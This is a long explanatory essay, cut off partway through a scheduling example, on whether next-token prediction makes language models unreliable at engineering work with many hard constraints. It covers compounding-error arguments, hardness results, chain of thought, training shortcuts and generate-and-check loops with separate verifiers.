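# Next-token prediction and engineering under many hard constraints

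## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models write fluent essays and stories, and people now also ask them for machine parts, circuits and backend services. A common claim is that language models are good at prose but unreliable at engineering because of how they generate text. An essay can be good in many different ways, but a part has to meet every dimension on its drawing. According to the claim, a system that predicts likely continuations will eventually get one of those dimensions wrong.

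Testing the claim requires some knowledge of the mechanism and some care with the word "exact", which people use to mean several different things.

### How a language model produces text

Before text reaches a model, a program cuts it into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that whole words make a poor unit because some languages put no spaces between words and because new words keep appearing. Pieces can combine to form words absent from the model's training data. A typical vocabulary has about 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026).

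Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin work through the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling procedure picks one word at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the process with the longer text until it produces a token that marks the end.

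A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, and as the temperature approaches zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token. A user can therefore turn the randomness off, which makes the output repeatable but not necessarily correct.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. With x for the prompt and z₁ to z_T for the tokens, the formula, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives in compact form, is:

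P(z₁ … z_T | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × P(z_T | x, z₁ … z_T₋₁)

In the toy example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. By this formula, any particular page of text has a tiny probability, even a good one. This doesn't matter for an essay, because another good page would do as well, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all acceptable outputs. A hard constraint is a condition that an output either meets or fails. It defines a set of valid outputs, and the chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. The loop does not compute that sum. If the outputs meet a requirement, it is because training has shaped the probabilities to favor valid outputs.

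Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. Pretraining adjusts the network to raise the probability of the true next token across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning continues training on examples of requests with good responses. Preference alignment then pushes the model towards whole answers that people prefer. "Next-token prediction" describes the goal of pretraining and the loop that outputs one token at a time. It does not describe the computation that produces each prediction, as the Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues. The essay compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, even though a person doing arithmetic is just doing arithmetic. Course notes from Calvin University give the opposing intuition that a model writing left to right cannot look ahead or plan the ending before it writes the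 beginning. Experiments are needed to determine which view is closer to the truth.

Current systems still run the token loop, but they put more around it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long intermediate working before its answer. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools and reading their results. A harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, returns feedback, runs checks and controls when the work may end. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, built a harness for simple mechanical parts. The agent writes code that describes a part, and the harness runs the code, measures the resulting solid and sends back the measurements. The harness does not let the agent declare the part finished until the agent has received measurements of the final version.

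### The popular form of the claim

The technology analyst Benedict Evans has made the argument since the first weeks of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*, Evans (2022) observed that nobody complains about a parody film scene that is 92% accurate, while a 2% error in a piece of JavaScript might break the whole thing. In *Unbundling AI*, Evans (2023) added that some questions have no wrong answers, or a wide range of right ones.

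Evans gave the fullest version of his claim in January 2025, in *Are better models better?*, which separates tasks where a better model gives a better result from tasks where the result is simply right or wrong. He asked ChatGPT's 4o model how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980, which the census puts at 21,982. He asked first without providing a source, then pointed the model to the census, then gave it the PDF, and finally told it where in the PDF to look. It never gave him the right number. The error bothered him less than having no way to detect it without doing all the work himself. He attributed the problem to the kind of system a language model is, one that produces "what a good answer would probably look like". He wrote that error rates were, as far as anyone knew, a fundamental property of the technology, but he left open whether scale or the new reasoning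 models would change that. *LLMs produce plausible noise*, a July 2026 blog post, drops that hedge and holds that only external, deterministic systems can make the output fit required criteria.

Two things in Evans's essay are hard to reconcile with the claim about engineering. He names software development as one of the two fields where generative AI succeeded early, because mistakes there are easy to see or test for. But software is a clear case of work with right and wrong answers, and JavaScript was his own example of such work in 2022. In practice, he distinguishes mistakes a user can catch from those a user can't. The elevator question has only one requirement and one acceptable answer, so a 2024 model's failure to read a number out of a census table is weak evidence about whether a model can satisfy forty conditions at once.

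### Three properties that the claim runs together

Three properties of a task can vary separately: how many different outputs would be acceptable, how many requirements an acceptable output must meet, and whether a checker exists. A checker is a procedure outside the model that decides whether an output meets a requirement.

| Task | Acceptable outputs | Hard requirements | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
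| A poem | Countless | None, or a few such as a fixed number of lines | None for quality |
| A Sudoku | One | Many: 27 rows, columns and boxes, plus the printed digits | Yes, a short program |
| A formal proof | Usually many | Many: every step must follow from the rules | Yes, a proof checker |
| An essay with a word limit | Countless | One | For the length only |
| A machined bracket | Many | Many: dimensions, hole positions, loads, material | In part: measurement, simulation, physical tests |

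Of the five, only the Sudoku has a single target. The formal proof must be completely exact, but the same theorem can be proved in different ways, and a near-perfect checker is available to verify the proof.

Prose can also have many hard requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives a sample prompt for a short essay about renewable energy. The essay must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight characters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Many essays would qualify, but none can contain the phrase "renewable energy", because both words contain "e". Requirements like these are called coupled constraints because they share variables, so meeting one restricts how the writer can meet another.

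Some checkers are more reliable than others. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on instructions that users add over the course of a conversation. Short programs check the format instructions and return the same verdict every time. For instructions about tone or audience, the benchmark relies mostly on another language model as judge. Switching judges moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the ranking of the models.

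### Many requirements, many solutions

Exact engineering requirements usually allow more than one right answer, though the word "exact" tends to suggest only one. In 2013 General Electric and GrabCAD, an online community of designers, held a contest to redesign a bracket that supports a jet engine during handling. Under the rules in GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge*, the new bracket had to fit inside the envelope of the old one, be made of a named titanium alloy, have no wall thinner than 0.05 inches, and use a pin and four bolts in fixed places. It had to carry 8,000 pounds vertically, 8,500 pounds horizontally, 9,500 pounds at 42 degrees from vertical, and a twisting load of 5,000 pound-inches. Among designs that met these requirements, lighter ones were better.

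The contest drew about 700 entries from 320 designers. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021), in *SimJEB*, later cleaned up and simulated 381 of the designs and sorted them into six categories, including solid blocks, arches and slender beams. Every category contained at least one of the designs with the best trade-offs between low mass and stiffness. Three of the 381 were invalid because they exceeded the permitted space. GE built ten shortlisted brackets and pulled on them with a testing machine, and nine survived the straight-line loads, according to GrabCAD's *And the winners are*. The winner weighed 327 grams, compared with 2,033 grams for the original. The bracket that broke had passed the simulation stage, so even in this well-specified contest, the simulation only approximated the requirement.

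*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,301 tasks across 26 professional engineering programs. Its checkers reopen the submitted files and test the properties the task demands, rather than comparing them with one reference solution, because engineering artifacts "rarely have a unique correct answer". The team tried the checkers on alternative valid solutions and on deliberately flawed ones. The 13 parts that Rodrigues and colleagues set have 122 checks in total, and the numerical checks have tolerance bands, so even a specified length can be met by a small range of lengths.

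"One exact target" and "many requirements" are therefore different conditions, and an argument about one does not apply to the other. To solve a Sudoku reliably, a model has to put nearly all its probability on one grid. For the bracket, it can spread the probability over thousands of shapes, as long as nearly all of them meet every requirement. This is hard because the requirements are coupled. For example, thickening an arm lowers the stress but adds mass and may push the part out of its envelope.

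### Per-requirement and joint success

There are two ways to score outputs against a list of requirements, and they can give very different results for the same model. Per-requirement success is the share of individual requirements met, averaged over outputs. Joint success is the share of outputs that meet every requirement. Vasileva and Xu and colleagues report both. For joint success, they score each requirement 1 if met and 0 if not, then multiply the scores, so a single failure makes the product 0. Gao and colleagues use the same rule for every task except design optimization, where a design must meet all its constraints before it earns any score for quality. An engineer would also require a design to meet every constraint, because a bracket with one misplaced bolt hole does not fit the engine.

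Suppose an output must meet k requirements and has probability q of meeting each one. If failures are independent, meaning that failing one requirement doesn't change the probability of failing another, the probability of meeting all k is qᵏ. With 20 requirements and q at 95%, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With q at 99%, it is about 82%.

| Per-requirement success | 5 requirements | 20 requirements | 100 requirements |
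|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A sceptic can point to the top row, where a score that looks competent is useless on a long list, and an optimist can point to the improvement down the columns. Cutting the failure rate on each requirement from 5% to 1% takes a twenty-requirement job from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, with no change in how the model produces text. Yann LeCun uses the same multiplication in his argument against these models, but applies it to tokens instead of requirements.

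The estimate of joint success depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. With twenty requirements and 95% success on each, an output fails one requirement on average. If every output fails exactly one, joint success is zero. If 5% of outputs fail every requirement and the rest fail none, joint success is 95%. The per-requirement score is the same in both cases, so it can't replace a measurement of joint success. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent for writing instructions of the kind quoted above. In a mechanical part, coupling between requirements could raise or lower joint success relative to the independent case, because one wrong thickness can spoil mass, strength and fit together, and fixing one requirement can break another.

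### Four views of the claim

Some hold that producing text one token at a time itself makes exact work fail, because a wrong token stays in the text and the chance of an error-free output shrinks with length. Others would have the model propose solutions and a separate checker decide which to accept. A more optimistic camp argues that models learn checkable tasks best, since a checker can grade their attempts during training. Some engineers think that, whether a person or a model produces the output, the hard part is stating the requirements fully and finding out whether the output meets them.

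## The view that producing text one token at a time makes exact work fail

Critics of next-token prediction make three arguments. One is that small errors compound as a text grows. Another is that a model must commit to each token without knowing whether a good continuation exists. The third is that training can teach a model a shortcut instead of the method a task requires. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

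### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University, pictures every possible output as a path through a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. Some of the paths form a smaller tree of correct answers. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that a 200-token answer is correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success falls to one half at about 70 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and at about 700 with 0.1%. Better training lowers the error rate, so the chance of success falls more slowly with length, but the decline is still exponential. In slides for a September 2025 seminar, LeCun called the problem "not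 fixable (without a major redesign)", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

The idea is older than large language models. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces a form of it to work from 2006 and 2010 on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) applied it to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on tasks where each step uses earlier results, such as long multiplication. Sceptics still cite *Faith and Fate*, but its experiments predate reasoning models.

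The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never undo one. LeCun's slides state the independence assumption, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats errors as permanent: it measures how far an output is from a reference output and assumes that adding tokens never brings the two closer. This fits a model that writes a wrong dimension into a file and moves on, but not a reasoning model that detects an error in its working and starts again, or an agent that goes back and edits the file. Measuring distance from a single reference also counts other valid designs as failures, which LeCun's tree of correct answers does not.

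Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a two-state process, in which a model is either on track or off track and has some chance of returning. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 1% at each step and gets back with probability 10%. Its chance of being on track then settles at 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%, however long it continues. In engineering, though, getting back on track has to include repairing the mistake, because a file with one wrong hole position is still wrong even if the model writes sensible code after it. We can only find out how often models make such repairs by measuring it.

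*Beyond Exponential Decay* challenges the single error rate instead. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, and errors concentrate in a few key tokens. With k key tokens out of n, the chance of success becomes:

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating the risk of error in a few key tokens becomes an advantage only when the text gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of error, the output has two errors on average and a 13% chance of having none. If all the risk is in ten key tokens, at 20% each, the average is still two errors, and the chance of having none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding another 200 routine tokens lowers the first output's chance to 2% but leaves the second's almost unchanged.

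The argument therefore depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows. An essay may need few of them. A file that describes a part with a hundred dimensions needs at least one for every dimension, so the chances of success are again multiplied together, this time across requirements instead of tokens. This reply helps explain why models can write long prose, but it gives less support to the claim that they can do engineering.

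When errors are not independent, accuracy can also fall faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on repetitive tasks with a fixed answer, where accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then fell to zero.

### Committing before the end is in sight

The compounding argument assumes an error rate without explaining it. In the look-ahead argument, the rate might be high because the right next token can depend on everything that could come after it.

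Let C stand for the event that the finished text meets a requirement. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that a model should use if it wants to write as it normally would, but only texts that satisfy C:

p(next token | text so far, C) = p(next token | text so far) × P(C | text so far and that token) / P(C | text so far)

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary prediction. The numerator is the chance that the text ends up valid if the model adds that token and then carries on as usual. The denominator is the same for every candidate token and makes the probabilities add up to one.

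For example, suppose a program writes four digits at random and they must sum to 20. Of the 10,000 possible strings, 633 qualify. Say the first digit is 1. If the second is 2, the last two must sum to 17, so only 2 of the 100 completions work (8, 9 and 9, 8). After 1, 1, the only completion is 9, 9. After 1, 0, the last two digits would have to sum to 19, which is impossible.

If the first digit is 1 and the second is d, exactly d completions work. Summing over d from 0 to 9 gives 45 valid completions out of the 1,000 possible after the first digit. The formula therefore gives 2 a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.045, or about 4%, as the second digit. The probability of 9 is 20%, and the probability of 0 is zero. A program that ignores the look-ahead factor writes 0 one time in ten, which leaves no valid way to complete the string.

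Computing the factor is easy here because only the running total matters, but in general it requires summing over every possible continuation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and ten free positions, the sum covers about 6 × 10⁴⁴ continuations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise describes how a model can compute each next-token probability with little computation even when conditioning exactly on a property of the whole text is hard.

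Someone who needs one working bracket does not need the exact probabilities, only a way to avoid dead ends. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that even this can be infeasible. They consider strings that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One example is:

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), followed by 1101

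Checking such a string is quick, because a program only has to substitute the values. Writing one from left to right is harder, because the model has to determine whether any solution starts with 1 before it writes the first digit after the formula. Lin and colleagues show how to turn any formula into a related one that always has a solution, and has one starting with 1 exactly when the original formula has a solution. A model that always predicted correctly which first digits were possible would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, SAT, in a single prediction. SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

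The result covers approximations too. For some requirements, no feasible model gets all the nonzero probabilities right even to within a constant factor. More data and training computation do not help, because the theorem holds even if the model has a different set of ideal weights for each input length. The only limits on the model are that its size and its time per token grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text.

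These results concern the worst case and sufficiently long inputs. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most checkable requirements are this hard, and the proof does not show that those for an ordinary bracket or backend service are.

### Which assumptions the hardness results need

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), on which many hardness results in computer science had relied. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed positive number. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a bound on the new algorithm's running time that grows more slowly than that but faster than any polynomial.

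Instead of ETH, the theorem of Lin and colleagues assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that some problem in NP cannot be solved by any collection of polynomial-size programs, one for each input length. The assumption allows separate programs, just as the theorem allows separate weights. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, so a proof that P = NP would refute it, but the refutation of ETH does not.

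*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem assuming only P ≠ NP. For some pairs of an efficient language model and an efficient checker, no efficient token-by-token model can produce exactly those outputs of the original model that the checker accepts. P versus NP remains open, so both results are conditional. The refutation removes a reason to say that the look-ahead computation must take exponential time, rather than just more than polynomial time.

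It changes even less in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Writing the working first

The hardness results describe limits on how much a model can compute between reading a prompt and writing the next token of an answer. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer can do more computation, and it can work through the problem in a different order from the one in which the answer is written.

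*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where the primes are large. A program can easily produce such sentences by picking two primes and multiplying them to get m. A model that writes the sentence from left to right has to produce m first and then factor it, which is infeasible if factoring large numbers is hard. If the model can use a scratchpad, it still produces one token at a time, but it can pick the primes and multiply them there, then copy the numbers into the sentence.

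Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model can write hidden text before the visible output, its set of possible outputs can be any nonempty set in NP. Hidden text after the output adds no power, because the output is already fixed by then.

A separate body of theory covers what a transformer can compute in one pass, meaning one run through its layers to produce one token. The number of layers is fixed, so a pass can carry out only a limited chain of dependent steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With enough written intermediate steps, transformers can simulate any computer program. In the proofs, the model writes out the simulated machine's state and memory as tokens,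 one step at a time.

What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps of working it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that adding steps in proportion to the logarithm of the input length helps little. Under a standard assumption, a transformer with that much working still can't determine whether one point in a directed network is reachable from another. Adding steps in proportion to the input length itself makes the transformer strictly more powerful. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates earlier bounds that relate working to computing time. If a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can decide a question in r steps, a transformer can decide it with on the order of r tokens of working. These results assume that numerical precision increases slowly with length.

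*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that some limits on a single pass can be proved without relying on unproved assumptions, and credits the first such proof for multilayer transformers of this kind to work from 2024. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The model got 20.6% right when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately.

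Limits on a single pass therefore do not apply to a reasoning model, but the problem itself can still be hard. If a user gives a model a large number and asks for its factors, the model can no longer choose the primes first. If a specification encodes a hard instance of SAT, polynomially many tokens of working will not always be enough unless P = NP. Conventional programs have the same limit, so it is not specific to next-token prediction. Working also takes time and costs money, and proving that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them.

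### When training teaches a shortcut

The compounding formula is based on the assumption that a model has learned to predict the next token well and makes occasional errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that a model can fail to learn this even for a simple task with plenty of training examples.

They attribute the failure to teacher forcing, the usual way to train a network on next tokens. During training, the network predicts each token of an answer from the true tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones, so its input always includes the correct answer up to that point.

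Their test task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms of linked points extend from one centre. Suppose the centre is 63 and the arms are 63→44→7→52 and 63→18→91→5. The prompt lists the links in random order and asks for the path from 63 to 52. The easy method is to trace the arm back from 52 to the centre, link by link, and then write the path in forward order.

Teacher forcing makes most of this unnecessary. When the network has to predict 7, its input already includes 63 and 44, so it only needs to find the link that leaves 44. It can predict 52 the same way. Only the first step, from 63 to 44, requires using the goal, because two links leave 63.

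Once the network has learned the trick, the later tokens no longer train it to use the backward method. Only one token still provides a signal for learning that method, and the network gets that token right reliably only if every step of its internal tracing is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare learning the method from this signal to a blind search through |C|ˡ combinations, where l is the number of steps and |C| is the number of candidate operations for each. They call the trick a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

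For each graph shape, the experimenters trained the models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All of them fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, they were right about one time in d, the same as picking an arm at random. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

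Two changes to training helped. In the first, the experimenters hid the true answer behind placeholder tokens, so the network had to work out the entire path from the graph. On most graphs the models failed to learn even the training examples, but on some easier ones they learned the task and solved new graphs. In the second, the network wrote the path backwards, from goal to centre, and accuracy rose sharply, even for models trained from scratch. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) accepts the placeholder result as further evidence against teacher forcing but notes that the method did not work consistently.

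Later experiments reproduced the failure and found more ways around it. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a left-to-right model again performed at chance on graphs with five arms, while diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order, were nearly perfect. Changing the training objective can also work. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also trains the model to predict the order in which later tokens will appear. The resulting model solved every test graph of the largest size tried, while models trained to predict several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state, and the network solved close to 100% of the graphs in every shape tested.

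Even ordinary next-token training can succeed if the graph is stored in the network's weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a model to memorise the links of one huge graph and learn the full paths to some of its end points. The model then found paths to end points whose full paths it had never seen. Its internal arrangement of the points reflected how many links separated them, which made the first step easy to choose. However, an engineer's specification is usually in the prompt, so engineering work is closer to the version of the task where the graph is in the prompt and ordinary next-token training fails.

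The direct reply to the training argument is again to write the working first, because a model that lists the path backwards before answering avoids the difficult first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves recommend training on such working, though they doubt that anyone can supply it for less structured tasks. Later training stages also reward models for complete answers they generate themselves, without a true answer to copy from. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in one training method, and separate tests are needed to determine whether current models can plan ahead.

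Bachmann and Nagarajan's example of a less structured task is writing stories. A good plot may require the author to settle the backstory before inventing the conflict it will resolve. They conjecture that a model trained with teacher forcing would learn to patch together a resolution from whatever came before, and would write dull stories with contrived endings. They concede that this is hard to test. If they are right, the training argument applies to fiction as much as to machine parts, so it can't explain why models would be good at one and bad at the other.

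## The view that models should propose and separate checkers should decide

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, agrees with the critics that a language model cannot guarantee exact work on its own. He still thinks models are useful for such work, because they can suggest plausible solutions to almost any problem. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose that a model generate candidate solutions and separate checkers decide which are correct.

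Their theoretical argument is that models retrieve approximate answers instead of working them out, because a model spends about the same time on each token, however hard the question is. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement follows from a set of logical premises, yet a model will produce "yes" or "no" as quickly as any other word. This argument is much weaker when a model writes out its working first.

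The rest of the argument came from experiments on planning. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with rules about when each is allowed and what it changes. In Blocksworld, for example, a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Every action affects which later actions are possible, so the requirements are tightly coupled. A program called VAL can check a plan exactly by following it step by step. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 small Blocksworld problems, but only one in Mystery Blocksworld, a version that disguises the same problems by renaming the actions and objects. The renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

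### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati's group calls its proposed system LLM-Modulo. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built versions of it for scheduling. One of their tasks is to plan a trip through three to ten cities, and the loop works like this:

1. A program writes a prompt containing the request, the required format and some examples.
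2. The model proposes an itinerary.
3. A checker, which the group calls a critic, tests whether a program can read the itinerary.
4. Three more critics test whether each stay has the right length, whether the necessary flights exist, and whether the traveller is in the right city for each event.
5. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections with the original request and the rejected itinerary in a new prompt, and the model tries again.
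6. If every critic approves, the system returns the itinerary. It gives up after ten rounds.

A critic is sound if it never approves an invalid answer. If every requirement has a sound critic, any answer the loop returns is correct. The loop returns an answer only if the model proposes a valid one before the rounds run out.

With GPT-4o as the generator, the loop raised success on trip planning from 3% to 40%, and on finding meeting times from 56% to 83%. On the 200 trips with ten cities, it raised the number of correct itineraries only from zero to six. The critics were just as reliable on these trips, but the model rarely proposed an itinerary that passed. For a user, though, getting no itinerary is much better than getting a wrong one that looks finished.

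People do not take part in the loop's repeated prompting. Experts help set up the rules for a type of problem once, and users help complete each specification before the loop starts. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer, as the trainer of the horse Clever Hans did.

### Models as judges of their own answers

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that fails to solve a problem might still recognise a correct solution and be able to act as its own critic. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4. The tasks were the two kinds of Blocksworld, combining four numbers to make 24, and colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. The tests used 100 problems of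 each type and allowed up to 15 rounds of proposals and criticism.

| Problem | One try | GPT-4 as critic | Sound critic, yes-or-no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-criticism lowered the score on three of the four problems, mainly because GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. On Blocksworld, it rejected some valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans.

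GPT-4 is an old model, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well current models judge their answers. There is also some evidence that models can check plans. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports that a model criticising household-robot plans in ordinary language caught most of the errors without a formal checker.

Catching most errors is weaker than soundness, and the difference matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose 5% of a generator's answers are correct, and a critic accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will accept 50 correct ones and about 48 wrong ones. Letting the generator retry makes the critic more likely to accept something, but an accepted answer still has an almost even chance of being wrong. *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that a learned checker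 with a low average error rate may also fail when a generator adapts to its verdicts.

### What reasoning models changed

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model solved 98% of the small Blocksworld problems, but only 24% of 110 harder ones that needed at least 20 steps. In a loop with a separate checker, it solved 98% of the harder problems within seven rounds. The loop also raised its score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 13% to 44%.

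The group also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It correctly identified 27 as unsolvable but produced full plans for 54, all of which were necessarily wrong. A plan checker can reject each of these plans, but rejecting any number of plans does not prove that no valid plan exists.

In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) describe reasoning models as "better generators" that produce correct candidates more often. They attribute the improvement to training in which a checker scores the model's attempts and successful kinds of attempts become more likely. They call this "train time LLM-Modulo", after their own framework. Show notes for Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a 2026 interview with Kambhampati, similarly describe models such as o1 as moving the verifier from the time of use into training.

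The group's claim that models can't plan by themselves no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 without tools, while the best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for controlling elevators, had 1,729 steps.

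Disguising the names reduced Gemini's score only from 245 to 231. Its written working showed it had recognised four of the domains despite the disguise, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, its score fell by seven tasks in total.

These results do not weaken the case for a separate checker. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to identify its valid plans. Their procedure was itself one round of generate-and-test. Checking a model's written reasoning would be a poor substitute for checking its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that training on checked answers made small models more accurate but did not reliably make their reasoning sufficient for a verifier to reach the answer.

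### How much repeated tries help

In the simplest combination of a model and a checker, the model keeps proposing answers until the checker accepts one. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an output has twenty independent requirements, each met 95% of the time, the probability p that one try meets them all is about 0.36. Five tries raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%, and ten raise it to about 99%. With a hundred such requirements, p is only 0.6%, and the first success takes about 170 tries on average. Retrying whole outputs therefore works well for moderately long lists of requirements but takes a lot of computation for very long ones.

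Real tries are not independent, because they are all tries at the same problem. If a model always solves 36% of problems and never solves the others, its average p is 0.36, but retrying gains nothing. A misreading of the request may also recur in every try. Stechly and colleagues measured the effect by giving GPT-4 the same prompt again and again until a sound checker accepted an answer. The formula, applied to their one-try scores, predicts much more improvement than they found:

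| Problem | One try | 15 tries, formula | 15 tries, measured | 25 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | 72% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 14% |

Feedback might help by making each try different from the last. In Blocksworld, telling GPT-4 about the first mistake in its plan raised success to 87% in 15 rounds, compared with 68% for repeating the prompt. In graph colouring, the same kind of feedback gave 37% success, slightly worse than repeating the prompt. The benefit of retries therefore has to be measured for each kind of work.

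### Leaving the search to a solver

In a second approach, the model only translates the request into formal constraints, and a conventional program called a solver searches for values that satisfy all of them.

Suppose a workshop has one machine, available from 9:00 to 15:00, and three jobs. Job A takes three hours, B takes two and C takes one. A must finish before B starts, and C must be finished by noon. If a, b and c are the starting times, the model could write:

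- a, b and c ≥ 9
- a + 3, b + 2 and c + 1 ≤ 15
- a + 3 ≤ b
- c + 1 ≤ 12
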